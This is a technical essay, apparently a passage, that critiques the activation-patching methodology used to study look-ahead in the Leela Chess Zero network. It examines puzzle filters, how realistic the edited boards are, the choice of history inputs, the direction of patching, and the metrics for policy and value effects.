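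Cruz then applies the filters of Jenner and colleagues to both lines. On the corrupted board, both first moves must still be legal, but Leela must give each a much lower probability. If an edit ruined only line A, Leela would probably switch to line B on the corrupted board. A patch might then raise the odds of B by copying that preference into the clean run. If the edit ruins both lines, Leela favours neither on the corrupted board.

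The pairs also cover a limited range of positions, because one small edit rarely ruins two unrelated lines. The edits that pass probably tend to change something both lines depend on, such as the defence of a piece that both attack. Cruz's puzzles may therefore have more closely related lines than a typical position with two good moves.

Cruz relaxed the rules differently for seven-move puzzles, because there are far fewer of them. The weaker network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and could give the reply any probability. That produced 2,200 puzzles, but some are easier, and in some the opponent has a real choice.

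In one sentence of the appendix, Cruz describes making the corrupted position by replacing moves in the game history. But later in the same appendix, Cruz describes adding, removing and moving pieces on the board, and says that most of the edits come from the implementation by Jenner and colleagues. In their released code, the script make_corruptions.py adds the edits to puzzles that have already passed the filters. Cruz also uses their fine-tuned version of Leela, which needs only the current board. The edits are therefore almost certainly changes to the board, and the sentence about game history is probably a mistake.

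### What the weaker network fails to respond to

Jenner and colleagues use the weaker network to separate shallow computation from deep computation. If an edit ruins a move for a simple reason, the weaker network should respond to it. If only Leela responds, the response must come from something in Leela that the weaker network lacks. They describe studying Leela on these inputs as studying what allows it to outperform the weaker network.

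The way the puzzles were selected makes the filter on edits easier to pass. The weaker network already gave the knight sacrifice a low probability, presumably because the move loses a knight and the network doesn't detect the mate that follows. If the mate contributed nothing to the move's probability, preventing the mate can't lower it. Any edit that prevents the mate without changing more visible features of the position will therefore pass. The filter rules out shallow reasons for an edit's effect that the weaker network can detect, but it doesn't distinguish between the remaining reasons.

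One of those reasons may be a pattern that the weaker network never learned. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues explains that, in the g6 puzzle, a network could learn that the sacrifice is often good when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h column. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can move to h6 and block the check. A network with 390,000 parameters has room for far fewer such patterns and exceptions than Leela. Leela would then respond to the edit and the weaker network would not, even if neither represented the rook's move as a future event.

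Jenner replied that patterns and look-ahead lie on a continuous spectrum, with Leela somewhere in the middle. That may be right about Leela, but the filter still isn't a reliable test of depth. The two networks differ in both how much they can store and how many steps they can compute, and either difference could explain why only Leela responds to an edit.

The two networks also differ in architecture. A convolutional layer passes information only between nearby squares, while a single attention layer can connect any two. Unless the weaker network has some way to combine information from the whole board, it may fail to respond to an edit just because it is far from the squares of the first move. The filter would then favour distant edits, including some with simple consequences.

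A better comparison would be a network with as many parameters as Leela but only a few layers, trained on the same games. It could store many patterns but would have few steps for working through a line. If it failed to respond to an edit, that would be better evidence of a computation that needs depth, although a shallow network can still learn some patterns poorly for other reasons.

A simpler test would be to patch with edits that were rejected only because the weaker network responds to them, and compare the resulting maps with the published ones. If h4 and its counterparts in other puzzles mattered as much as they do in the published maps, the weaker network would contribute little to the selection of edits. The experiment needs no new training, because Jenner and colleagues released the weaker network and the unfiltered puzzles.

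The filters also don't guarantee that a puzzle will show an effect. Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues had manually examined some of the puzzles that show no effect and could explain many of them, but he acknowledged that this might not convince readers.

### Selection by Leela's own output

The researchers choose the puzzles and edits partly by Leela's outputs, then use them to study Leela. This selection guarantees that the two boards in each pair produce very different outputs, so large effects somewhere in the network are expected. It doesn't determine which squares or layers will show them, because the filters use only the outputs of the two networks and not their internal activations.

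But this selection excludes Leela's failures. Suppose an edit ruins the knight sacrifice, and Leela still gives the move 60%. The first filter removes that candidate from the dataset. The share of such failures among all edits that ruin a move only later in the line would show how reliably Leela detects these consequences. The remaining pairs can help explain how Leela detects them, but can't show how often it does.

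Leela can also underrate the old best move on the corrupted board, and none of the filters uses a chess engine to check that the move is actually bad there. With a few hundred candidates per puzzle, some may lower Leela's probability for the move below 10% even though it still wins. Patching from such a position would locate the source of Leela's mistake. An engine could identify these pairs so that they can be removed or studied separately.

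Jenner and colleagues say that they didn't tune any of the filters on interpretability results. They looked at a few puzzles and chose rules that gave positions and edits they found interesting. They describe the exact limits for the edits as somewhat arbitrary. If this account is right, they didn't set the filters to make h4 or any other square stand out.

According to the post, Jenner and colleagues began filtering puzzles with the weaker network after getting noisy results on unfiltered puzzles, and kept doing so when the results improved. Before automating the search for edits, they had also seen that manual edits made patching more informative. This is a normal way to develop a method, and the sharper results may well reflect a real difference between hard and easy puzzles. But it means that the average effects describe positions the researchers chose partly because the effects were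 clearer there. Applying the same filters unchanged to new puzzles and a different strong network would be a fairer test.

### One edit per puzzle

The ranking leaves each puzzle with a single edit, so each map of patching effects traces only one fact about the position. The chosen edits are also not typical of those that pass the filters. Minimizing the change in the weaker network's distribution favours edits that affect little apart from the main line, and disfavours moving the player's own pieces, since that changes which moves are legal. Averaging over 22,500 puzzles limits the influence of any one edit but doesn't remove this bias.

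Edits that pass the filters but are not ranked first could serve as a check. In the invented example, the pawn on h6 prevents the mate by blocking the column, and the bishop on e7 prevents it by guarding h4. If patching from both corrupted positions gave large effects at h4 in the middle layers, that square would seem to hold information about whether the rook's move works. If only the position with the pawn gave a large effect there, h4 might hold narrower information, such as whether the h column is open.

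## Legal, reachable and typical: keeping the edited board realistic

Leela learned from positions that arose in games, but a script generates the corrupted positions. If an edited board is unlike anything in the training games, the probability of the old best move may fall because the network handles the board badly, even though the move is still good. Researchers could not detect this error from the resulting patching map.

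Researchers can require an edited board to be legal, reachable or typical. A legal board passes a list of rule checks. A reachable board can be produced by legal moves from the start of the game. A typical board resembles the positions in the network's training data. Every reachable board is legal, but many legal boards could never occur in a game, and a reachable board can be so unusual that the network has learned little about it.

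### What the rule checks cover

Jenner and colleagues discard every edit that produces an illegal board. Their example is a board on which the opponent of the player to move is in check. This can't occur in a game, because the opponent has just moved, and no move may leave one's own king under attack. They use a programming library for the rules of chess, and its code, python-chess' *Source code for chess*, lists the faults that it can report in a position:

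| Subject | Faults |
|---|---|
| Kings | a side has no king, or there are too many kings |
| Numbers | a side has more than 8 pawns or more than 16 pieces |
| Pawns | a pawn is on row 1 or row 8 |
| Castling | a recorded right to castle doesn't fit the squares of the king and rook |
| En passant | the recorded en passant square is invalid |
| Check | the side that has just moved is in check, or the side to move is in check from too many pieces or in a way that no last move could have caused |

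Because python-chess lets a user set up arbitrary positions, the user has to run these tests explicitly. Newer versions also have a test for checks that no last move could have caused, so two researchers with different versions may discard slightly different boards.

Castling rights need care when an edit moves a king or a rook. If an edit moves White's rook off h1 while White may still castle, the recorded right no longer fits the board, and the library reports a fault. The script can then discard the edit or delete the right. Deleting the right saves the edit, but the two inputs then differ on all 64 squares, so researchers can no longer attribute a patching effect to the rook. Jenner and colleagues don't describe how they treat this case.

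En passant is a pawn capture available only on the move right after an opposing pawn advances two squares. python-chess records a square for a potential en passant capture and has a separate test for whether the capture is possible. If an edit removes the advanced pawn, the recorded square is wrong.

### Legal boards that no game can produce

A white bishop on a1 behind a white pawn on b2 passes all of these checks, but no legal game can reach this position. Pawns never move backwards, so the pawn must still be on its starting square. A bishop can only get to a1 through b2, and no bishop starts on a1. A script that moves pieces to arbitrary empty squares can still put one there.

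The pawn on h6 in the g6 puzzle may have the same problem. The mate works only if the black king can't escape to g7, so either White guards that square or a black piece, quite possibly a pawn, occupies it. Black pawns start on row 7, so a black pawn on h6 must have moved straight from h7 or captured from g7. If black pawns are still on both of those squares, the edited board is legal but unreachable. A white pawn on h6 would usually avoid the problem, because it could have advanced up the column.

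Moving a bishop can also make a position unrealistic. A bishop stays on one colour for the whole game, but about half of the empty squares on a typical board are the other colour. If the side still has both bishops, moving one to such a square puts both on the same colour. A game can produce this only if a pawn promotes to a bishop, which players hardly ever choose because a queen can make all of a bishop's moves. It is impossible while that side has all eight pawns.

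Adding a pawn can create a similar conflict. A side with seven pawns and two queens must have promoted its eighth pawn. An edit that gives it an eighth pawn stays within the library's limits but produces an unreachable board.

No short list of tests can establish that a board is reachable, though a script can quickly rule out some unreachable boards. For example, pawns change columns only by capturing, so the pawn structure sets a minimum number of captures, which can't exceed the number of missing enemy pieces. A board can pass this test and still be unreachable for another reason. Proving that a board is reachable requires a sequence of legal moves that leads to it from the starting position. Such a sequence exists for the clean boards because they come from Lichess puzzles, which are taken from real games. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues describe a test of reachability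 for the edited boards.

Removing a pawn is the safest of the three types of edit, because the opponent could usually have captured that pawn earlier in the game.

### Unusual positions

A network that receives only the current board has no record of how the position arose, so an unreachable board is a problem only if it contains patterns the network hasn't learned to process. A third black pawn near the king may do less harm than four white knights, even though the knights are reachable in a game and the pawn is not. Typicality matters most for patching. Legality and reachability are useful mainly because they are easier to define.

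Typicality is also a matter of degree. Almost every middlegame position is new, so a position is typical if it has familiar features, even if it never appeared in the training data. Even the clean boards are somewhat atypical, because they come from games between people, while Leela's training games come from self-play, and because the selection of puzzles favours sacrifices.

Sandmann and colleagues provide evidence that how typical a board is of the training data can matter. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move is the top candidate at some intermediate layer but not in Leela's output. On each puzzle they ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the correct move, but they think the network most likely never encountered them. They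 attribute the errors to a preference for safe moves that suits most training positions. All 8,648 boards come from real games, so they would pass checks of legality and reachability.

Leela Zero's trouble with Go ladders of unusual starting length also suggests that unusual positions can mislead a network even when they arise naturally. A script that rearranges pieces may well create more such positions.

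### A board without a past

The original Leela network also takes past boards as input, and an edited board has none. Sandmann and colleagues describe the input as 112 numbers per square, plus a fixed positional code. The current board and the seven before it supply 13 numbers each, 12 for the types of piece and one that marks a repeated position, so past boards account for 91 of the 112. Of the remaining eight numbers, four are for castling rights, one is for the side to move, one is for the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and two are constants left over from older networks.

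Jenner and colleagues tried three substitutes for the missing boards, and all are unnatural. Filling them with zeros combines a full board with an empty history, which presumably occurs in training only near the start of a game, if at all. Copying the current board gives a history in which no piece has moved. An invented sequence can follow the rules, but its moves have no purpose.

In some positions, the choice of history changed the output, and that change may have no basis in the game itself. The best move depends on earlier moves only when they determine whether an en passant capture is available, which none of the 112 numbers records directly, or when they matter for draws by repetition. But Jenner and colleagues point out that the opponent's last move may help a network with limited computation identify the current threats. If Leela uses such clues, an invented history gives it false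 ones.

False clues can also distort patching results. If the corrupted position in the g6 puzzle keeps the clean position's history, the pawn on h6 seems to have just appeared. An effect from patching h6 could then come from the closed h column or from the pawn's sudden appearance.

Jenner and colleagues avoided this by using a fine-tuned network that needs no history. It matched the original network on their puzzles and in games between the two. Some attention heads they had interpreted before the fine-tuning also seemed to do the same job afterwards, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

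That leaves open whether the fine-tuning changed how the network arrives at its moves. Sandmann and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They kept the original network, downloaded the game behind each puzzle and replayed it to recover the real history, so their clean runs use entirely natural inputs. They gave each edited board the history of its clean counterpart. They acknowledge that this is slightly unlike the training data, because no legal move leads from the last past board to the edited one. To test whether it affected their conclusions, they generated the edits and ran the patching again in two other settings:

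| Setting | Past of the clean board | Past of the edited board | Input numbers that an added pawn changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, real history | the real game | the clean board's real game | 1 |
| Original network, repeated board | copies of the clean board | copies of the edited board | 8 |
| Fine-tuned network | none | none | 1 |

In all three settings, the edit changes only the numbers for the pawn's own square. Leela repeats the current board when it receives a position without a history, so the second setting is at least one the engine uses in practice.

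Sandmann and colleagues report the same qualitative results in all three settings. The repeated boards show the pawn on h6 throughout, so its sudden appearance can't be causing the general pattern of effects. The results from the original network also make it unlikely that fine-tuning produces the pattern. However, they give no figures for the two repetitions, so the effects may differ noticeably in size. The check also covers only the history. All three settings use the same types of edit, so a strange arrangement of pieces on the current board is strange in all of them.

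### How the selection can favour mistakes

Selecting edits may make such mistakes more common among the chosen pairs than among edited boards in general. Suppose that 300 of a puzzle's edits leave the old best move as good as before, and that Leela wrongly gives this move a probability below 10% on 1% of the resulting boards. An average of three faulty edits per puzzle would then pass the filter on Leela's probability.

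The filter based on the weaker network would probably accept them. Nothing important has changed on these boards, so the weaker network's probabilities may hardly change. Edits that hardly change these probabilities rank higher in the final ranking, so a faulty edit might rank above a sound one.

Sandmann and colleagues reduce this risk by also requiring Leela's evaluation to fall by more than 0.1 on the edited board. Jenner and colleagues only require that it doesn't rise by more than 0.1. If the old best move still wins, the evaluation should stay about the same, and the stricter condition would reject the edit. But the policy head and the value head use the same 15 layers, so an error in those layers can affect both.

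Under the stricter condition, 20,670 (87.6%) of the 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves in Sandmann and colleagues' version of the dataset still have at least one valid edit. So there may be room for further filters, such as a test of pawn structure or a ban on moving bishops to squares of the other colour.

### Checks on edited boards

Most of the checks below are proposals. They apply to the edited board, not to the mixture of two boards that every patched run creates.

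| Check | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the patching with other histories | two further rounds of generating edits and patching | done by Sandmann and colleagues |
| Confirm the edit's effect with a search engine | hours on one processor core | proposal |
| Evaluate the board after the old best move | one more forward pass per pair | proposal |
| Count output changes after harmless edits | hours on one processor core | proposal |
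| Compare results across types of edit | smaller samples | proposal |
| Use two positions from one parent | fewer and larger edits | proposal |
| Take both positions from real games | a large search with few useful matches | proposal |

A search engine such as Stockfish, which evaluates moves by searching through possible continuations, can confirm that the edit ruins the old best move. For the g6 puzzle, it would evaluate the edited board twice, once after the knight sacrifice and once after White's best alternative. If the sacrifice still wins, the researcher discards the pair. At one second per evaluation, 22,500 pairs take 12.5 hours on one processor core, or about half an hour on a 24-core machine like the one Sandmann and colleagues used. They have already done a larger job of this kind on clean boards, using Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in the 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets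 wrong.

Stockfish now uses a small neural network to evaluate positions, and strange boards might mislead that network too. This matters less when the puzzle leads to mate or the win of a piece within a few moves, because Stockfish's search will usually reach that outcome. But Stockfish can only confirm that the move has become bad. Leela may have lowered the move's probability for another reason, such as an unfamiliar arrangement of pawns.

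A researcher can also play the original board's best move on the edited board and read Leela's value head for the new position. In the 8,648 puzzles, the value head gave the player an average winning probability of 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. It often rated the position as winning once the move was played, even though the policy head had given another move a higher probability. If the winning probability stays high after the knight sacrifice on an edited board, the policy head's low probability for the sacrifice is probably a mistake. This check needs the least computation of those in the table, but it misses any error that persists after the move.

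**Harmless edits.** To measure how often Leela's output changes without a cause, a researcher could apply 20 random edits to each of 1,000 puzzles and use an engine to select the edits that leave the old best move as good as before. The error rate is the share of these edits for which Leela's probability for that move falls below 10%. If each puzzle has 300 harmless edits and errors are independent, even a 0.1% error rate would leave about a quarter of puzzles with at least one faulty edit, and a 1% rate would leave about 95% with at least one.

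**Types of edit.** The researcher can divide the existing pairs into added pawns, removed pawns and moved pieces, and average the patching results for each group. The removed-pawn group is the most useful because removing a pawn rarely produces an unreachable board. If this group shows the same pattern as the other two, unrealistic boards are unlikely to explain it. If the pattern is much weaker in this group, the results from the other two need a closer look. The comparison requires no new patching, but there may be few pawn removals. In the earlier example of a board with 20 pieces, they were only 10 of the 538 possible edits. If the script chose them in that proportion, 22,500 puzzles would include about 420 pawn removals.

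Two positions from the same parent are both reachable, and they share seven real past boards. The original network could therefore process both without fine-tuning or an invented history.

Lichess puzzles are well suited to this design. Cruz calls the opponent's move that leads into a puzzle the zeroth move. This move is often a mistake that makes the winning combination possible. The clean position would be the one after the mistake, and the corrupted position the one after a better move from the same parent position. Using an engine's top move would also keep the corrupted position fairly typical.

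But a position usually has only 30 to 40 legal moves, and the better move might, for example, capture the knight that was about to be sacrificed, so many puzzles would have no suitable pair.

The strictest check requires both positions to have occurred in real games. To find such pairs, a script would store the full board for every position in a large collection, plus each version with one piece removed, along with the side to move and the castling rights. Two positions that differ by one extra pawn, or by the square of one piece, would share an entry. A board with 20 pieces needs 21 entries, so ten million such positions would need about 210 million, which an ordinary computer can handle.

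Useful matches would be rare. Most matches would come from openings and simple endgames, where different games often reach nearly the same position, and few would have a hidden combination on only one of the two boards. The two games would also usually have different histories, so the original network's inputs would differ on many squares. A researcher would still need the fine-tuned network to keep the difference small.

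## Which run to patch and what to measure

A researcher can patch either the clean run or the corrupted run. The chess studies discussed so far patch the clean run, inserting activations from the corrupted position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this noising. The reverse, inserting clean activations into the corrupted run, is called denoising. The names are slightly misleading for chess, where the corrupted input is an ordinary board with no random noise.

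In the g6 puzzle, patching the corrupted vector for h4 into the clean run tests whether the network needs the clean vector to prefer the knight sacrifice. Patching the clean vector for h4 into the corrupted run, where a pawn on h6 blocks the rook, tests whether that vector is enough to restore that preference. A component can pass either test and fail the other.

### Two squares, two verdicts

Suppose that after some middle layer, only h4 and h8 hold information about whether the h column is open. The sacrifice has log odds of 2 (a probability of 88%) in the clean run and −3 (5%) in the corrupted run. If the two squares carry the same fact, the later layers may favour the sacrifice as long as at least one of them has its clean vector. The later layers might instead require clean vectors on both squares, or each square might contribute half of the difference. Patching h4 alone gives these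 results:

| How the later layers use h4 and h8 | Corrupted h4 in the clean run | Clean h4 in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either square is enough | log odds stay at 2 | log odds rise from −3 to 2 |
| Both squares are required | log odds fall from 2 to −3 | log odds stay at −3 |
| Each square adds half | log odds fall from 2 to −0.5 | log odds rise from −3 to −0.5 |

If either square is enough on its own, patching a corrupted h4 into the clean run does no damage, because h8 still has the information. A researcher who patched only in this direction would wrongly conclude that h4 is irrelevant. If both squares are required, patching clean activations into the corrupted run is misleading instead, because a clean h4 can't restore anything while h8 is still corrupted.

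Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first two cases as OR and AND gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes their examples and adds the third case, which it calls an ADDER gate. Patching in either direction finds every input of an ADDER gate, but finding every input of an AND gate requires patching corrupted activations into the clean run, and finding every input of an OR gate requires patching clean activations into the corrupted run. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of language models, therefore proposes using both directions together.

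Real networks also contain components that partly compensate when another is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a language-model study in which other components made up for about 70% of what a disrupted component had contributed. If Leela's heads did the same, disrupting a head that normally adds 1.5 to the sacrifice's logit would lower that logit by only 0.45.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run is harder to interpret at late layers, because a late clean activation already includes the results of all the earlier clean processing. A clean vector for g6 might therefore restore the sacrifice even though h4 is still corrupted. This would show that g6 holds enough information by that layer, but h4 may still have helped put it there.

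After the last layer, the policy head's formula shows exactly how far the two directions can differ. Let a and b be the policy head's vectors for the knight's starting square and for g6 in the clean run, and a′ and b′ the same vectors in the corrupted run. Patching g6 then changes the logit of the sacrifice as follows:

corrupted into clean: a fall of a · (b − b′)

clean into corrupted: a rise of a′ · (b − b′)

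The two changes differ by (a − a′) · (b − b′), so they are equal if the edit leaves the starting square's vector unchanged. Cruz found that patching starting squares had little effect in three-move puzzles where the first two moves share a target. This suggests the two directions may give similar results for g6 at this point, but they could differ considerably in earlier layers.

Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all patch corrupted activations into the clean run. Their maps therefore show which activations are necessary for the clean run's output, but they can miss a square whose information is also stored elsewhere. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run, using the same pairs, would take another 960 runs per puzzle. It wouldn't require new edits, because the filters already ensure that the clean board's best move is legal on the corrupted board.

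### Squares, heads and paths

Patching one square's vector after a given layer shows where on the board information is at that point in the network, but not which component put it there. Information in a square's vector can also persist from layer to layer, so a large effect from patching h4 after layer 10 could come from information that arrived several layers earlier. The first layer at which the effect becomes large is a better guide to when the information arrived.

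A researcher can also patch the output of one attention head at a time, which takes 360 runs per puzzle to cover all of Leela's heads. This identifies heads that carry a difference between the two positions, but not which squares they carry it between. Patching each head's output on one receiving square at a time would narrow this down, but would take 23,040 runs per puzzle.

A head's output can differ between the runs because the squares carry different information or because the head gives them different attention weights. Different weights are quite possible in Leela, because smolgen lets a pawn on h6 change the weight between two other squares. Patching only the attention weights would separate the two causes.

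Which heads show an effect also depends on the edit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found three heads that copy the correct name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with almost every method they tried when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". The chess studies use one edit per puzzle, so they may miss heads for the same reason.

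An ordinary patch can affect everything in the later layers, but in path patching the researcher lets the patch reach only one later component. Suppose that patching either a head in layer 10 or L12H12 lowers the odds of the sacrifice. The earlier head may work entirely through L12H12, or it may affect the output by another route, with L12H12 only strengthening or weakening its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers can't distinguish these arrangements with ordinary patching.

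To test the path between the two heads, the researcher would take three steps:

1. Run the network on the clean position and store its activations.
2. Recompute the output of L12H12 as if only the layer 10 head had its corrupted output, with every other head unchanged.
3. Put the recomputed output of L12H12 into a new clean run and measure the change in the sacrifice's log odds.

Leela has 60,480 pairs of heads in different layers, so testing every path in every puzzle would take a lot of compute. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units such as whole vectors, then smaller units, and using path patching last.

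Path patching is also harder in Leela than in most modern transformers, which normalize only the copy of the residual stream that a layer reads. Leela normalizes the residual stream itself, so the layer 10 head's output is rescaled along with everything else on the square before it reaches L12H12. The researcher has to decide whether to recompute this rescaling or keep it at its clean value. Jenner and colleagues mention that the normalization makes some techniques harder to apply, though it didn't affect their own experiments.

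Patching several units together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward parts of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint patch had a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as the sum of the single-layer effects. The same could happen with groups of squares. If h4 and h8 each hold a copy of the same fact, patching either one alone into the clean run does nothing, but patching both has the full effect.

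### Setting one attention entry to zero

When Jenner and colleagues cut the connection between two squares, they set a single attention weight to zero. In the g6 puzzle, the weight in L12H12 that matters most for their argument determines how much information g6 receives from h4. The head's output on g6 is a weighted sum over all 64 squares:

output(g6) = Σ w(g6, j) v(j)

Here v(j) is the information that square j sends and w(g6, j) is its weight. Setting w(g6, h4) to zero removes the whole term for h4. Patching the head's output replaces the entire sum with its corrupted value, which changes only what differs between the two positions, but across all 64 squares.

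*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows the difference between patching a component and removing it in a simplified network where each component adds to the output separately. Suppose a component has activation α in the run that receives the patch and α + δ in the other run, and each unit of activation adds β to the output. Patching the component changes the output by βδ, while removing it changes the output by −βα. The size of one change does not limit the size of the other.

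For example, let β be 1. If the activation is 5 in the clean run and 4.8 in the corrupted run, patching in the corrupted value lowers the output by 0.2, while setting the activation to zero lowers it by 5. This component contributes a lot to the output but hardly responds to the edit. If the activation is 0 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, patching lowers the output by 3 and zeroing has no effect.

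A large effect from zeroing the entry from h4 to g6 therefore shows that the network uses this connection, but not that the connection carries information about the pawn on h6. The chess studies partly address this limitation by also patching whole heads.

A more direct test would replace only the term w(g6, h4) v(h4) with its value from the corrupted run. Like zeroing, this would target a single pair of squares, and like patching, it would change only the information that differs between the runs. It would also avoid a side effect of zeroing. Attention weights normally add up to 1, but setting one to zero makes the total less than 1 unless the rest are rescaled.

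### Measuring the change in the move

The log odds of the correct move compare it with all other legal moves together, while a logit difference compares it with one chosen alternative. An invented position with three legal moves illustrates how these measures behave. S is the knight sacrifice, Q is the second-best move on the clean board, and R is the best move on the corrupted board.

| Run | Logits of S, Q and R | Probability of S | Log odds of S | S minus Q | S minus R |
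|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 1.69 | 2 | 3 |
| Patch lowers S | 2, 2, 1 | 42% | −0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch raises R | 4, 2, 4 | 47% | −0.13 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch halves every logit | 2, 1, 0.5 | 63% | 0.53 | 1 | 1.5 |

The first two patches lower the probability of the sacrifice by similar amounts, one by making the sacrifice less attractive and the other by making a different move more attractive. Like the probability, the log odds can't distinguish between these patches, but the difference between S and Q changes only when the sacrifice itself becomes less attractive.

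Cruz found a real example of the second kind. In most of the patching plots, the effect on squares outside the main line increases sharply at the last layer. The increase usually came from the target square of Leela's top move on the corrupted board. The patch copies in the vector that gives this move its high logit, which lowers the odds of the original move without changing the original move's logit. The increase therefore doesn't mean that these squares held information about the original line.

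Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for language models, partly because components that raise both answers' logits equally don't affect it. For a chess pair, the best move on the corrupted board is the natural alternative answer, but it has to be legal on both boards. Log odds don't require choosing an alternative, so they are easier to average over thousands of puzzles. Reporting the correct move's logit as well would show whether a fall in its log odds comes from a lower logit for that move or higher logits for its competitors.

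None of these measures can rule out general damage. The last patch in the table only makes the network less decisive, but it lowers the log odds and both logit differences. When the corrupted run is patched instead, the same effect can look like a partial recovery. If S's logit is 3 below R's in the corrupted run, halving every logit reduces the gap to 1.5, even though the patch has restored nothing about the sacrifice.

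Probability can hide a patch's effect when it starts near 0 or 1. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one head known to work against the correct answer lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to stand out from the other heads, though the logit difference did reveal this head. Chess pairs have a similar limit, since Leela gives the old best move less than 10% on the corrupted board. In the clean run, if the sacrifice starts at 95%, a patch can raise it by at most 5 percentage points.

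A large effect can also appear as a small change in probability. In a puzzle that Leela gets wrong, Sandmann and colleagues set one attention entry in L12H12 to zero, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. That is a drop of less than 5 percentage points, but it reduces the log odds by 1.79.

Log-probability is sensitive to small changes in a probability near zero, but it barely changes when the probability is near 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.9% increases log-probability by only 0.009 but log odds by 2.3. Cruz's text describes log odds reduction as a fall in log-probability, which is a different quantity. When a probability drops from 50% to 13%, log-probability falls by 1.35 and log odds fall by 1.90.

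### Measuring the change in the evaluation

For the value head, one simple measure is V, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Suppose V is 0.75 on the clean board and 0 on the corrupted board. A researcher patches the corrupted vector for h4 into the clean run, and V falls to 0.45. The share of the change that the patch reproduces, calculated in the same way as Du's effect in Go, is

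(V_clean − V_patched) / (V_clean − V_corrupted) = (0.75 − 0.45) / (0.75 − 0) = 40%

If the patched run had started from the corrupted position instead, a V of 0.45 would mean a clean vector had restored 60% of the difference. A reported share is therefore hard to interpret without the direction of the patch. Zhang and Nanda scale the logit difference the same way, with 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run.

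The share becomes unreliable if the edit barely changes the evaluation. If V is 0.75 on the clean board and 0.70 on the corrupted one, a patch that lowers it to 0.65 has a share of 200%, even though it changes V by only 0.10. It is safer to report the change in V as well, and to leave out pairs of boards whose evaluations are close.

V is also 0 both for a certain draw and for even chances of winning and losing. The log odds of winning, which Jenner and colleagues use instead, distinguish these two cases but don't distinguish a draw from a loss. An edit that turns a win into a draw would change the log odds of winning about as much as an edit that turns a win into a loss, but it would change V only about half as much as the edit that produces a loss.

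### What the value head shows in Leela

Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for the policy network in the abstract of their June 2024 preprint. The conference version's abstract refers to the policy and value network, and a new appendix repeats the patching and zeroing experiments using the log odds of winning as the measure. The appendix reports the same overall pattern as for the policy head, but mostly in graphs.

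The paper gives a number for only one effect, a drop of 0.49 in the log odds of winning for L12H12. That would reduce a 50% chance of winning to about 38%. The text describes the drop as the result of ablating the head, but the number accompanies a map of patched heads, so it is probably the average effect of patching.

The one new finding is that L14H3, a head in the last layer, stands out more than L12H12. It seems very important to the value head but not to the policy head. The map's colour scale reaches 1.0, so the average effect of L14H3 may be about twice that of L12H12. Jenner and colleagues don't investigate what L14H3 does. It might gather information about who is winning into squares that the value head reads but that the policy head doesn't use to score the correct move.

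Jenner and colleagues expected similar results for the policy and value heads because the two heads share 15 layers. The value results show that the patching effects aren't limited to the small policy head or to the way it scores moves. But the value results aren't independent evidence of look-ahead, because they come from the same layers, puzzles and edits as the policy results.

### Choosing pairs for a study of evaluation

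Jenner and colleagues chose edits that change the best move, so some may hardly change the evaluation. Their filter on Leela's evaluation only limits increases in V, so an edit that leaves V unchanged passes.

Ruining the only winning move normally removes the player's advantage, but Leela's value head doesn't always reflect that advantage before the edit. Sandmann and colleagues report an average winning probability of 63.0% on the puzzles Leela solves, which leaves room for a large fall in many of them. The average is only 21.6% on the 8,648 puzzles it gets wrong, which leaves much less room.

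In one of these, the player can force checkmate with a queen sacrifice, but the value head gives a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. V is therefore about −0.95, and an edit that prevents the mate can lower it by at most 0.05, which would leave almost nothing for patching to measure at the value head. One move later, after the queen sacrifice, the value head gives a 99.8% chance of winning.

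A study of evaluation would need to replace the limit on increases in V with a minimum change, such as

V(x) − V(x′) ≥ 0.3

where x is the clean position and x′ the corrupted one. Sandmann and colleagues already require a fall of more than 0.1. That helps, but at the threshold a patch that moves V by just 0.03 would have a share of 30%. The study could also drop the requirement that Leela gives the old best move less than 10% on the corrupted board, since an edit can change who is winning without changing the best move.

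The filters that use the weaker network would also have to change. They now compare its move probabilities on the two boards, but an extra black pawn far from the action may leave these almost unchanged while making White's position worse for an obvious reason. The filters should instead compare the weaker network's evaluations and keep edits that change Leela's V a lot and the weaker network's V very little. That would reject most edits that matter only because they change the material balance.

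## What the pairs have located in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues averaged patching effects over about 22,500 puzzles and found the same pattern as in the g6 puzzle. The largest effect is on the edited square in the early layers, on the 3rd move target square in the middle layers and on the 1st move target square in the late layers. Two later studies patched the same network with pairs built in nearly the same way, and found that the middle-layer effect on the 3rd move target square depends heavily on the kind of line a puzzle contains and also appears in many puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

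### From the edited square to the first move

As in the g6 puzzle, the early and late stages follow largely from the setup, but the middle stage doesn't. In that puzzle, the information about h6 could have gone straight to g6, or stayed on the black king's square or the rook's starting square.

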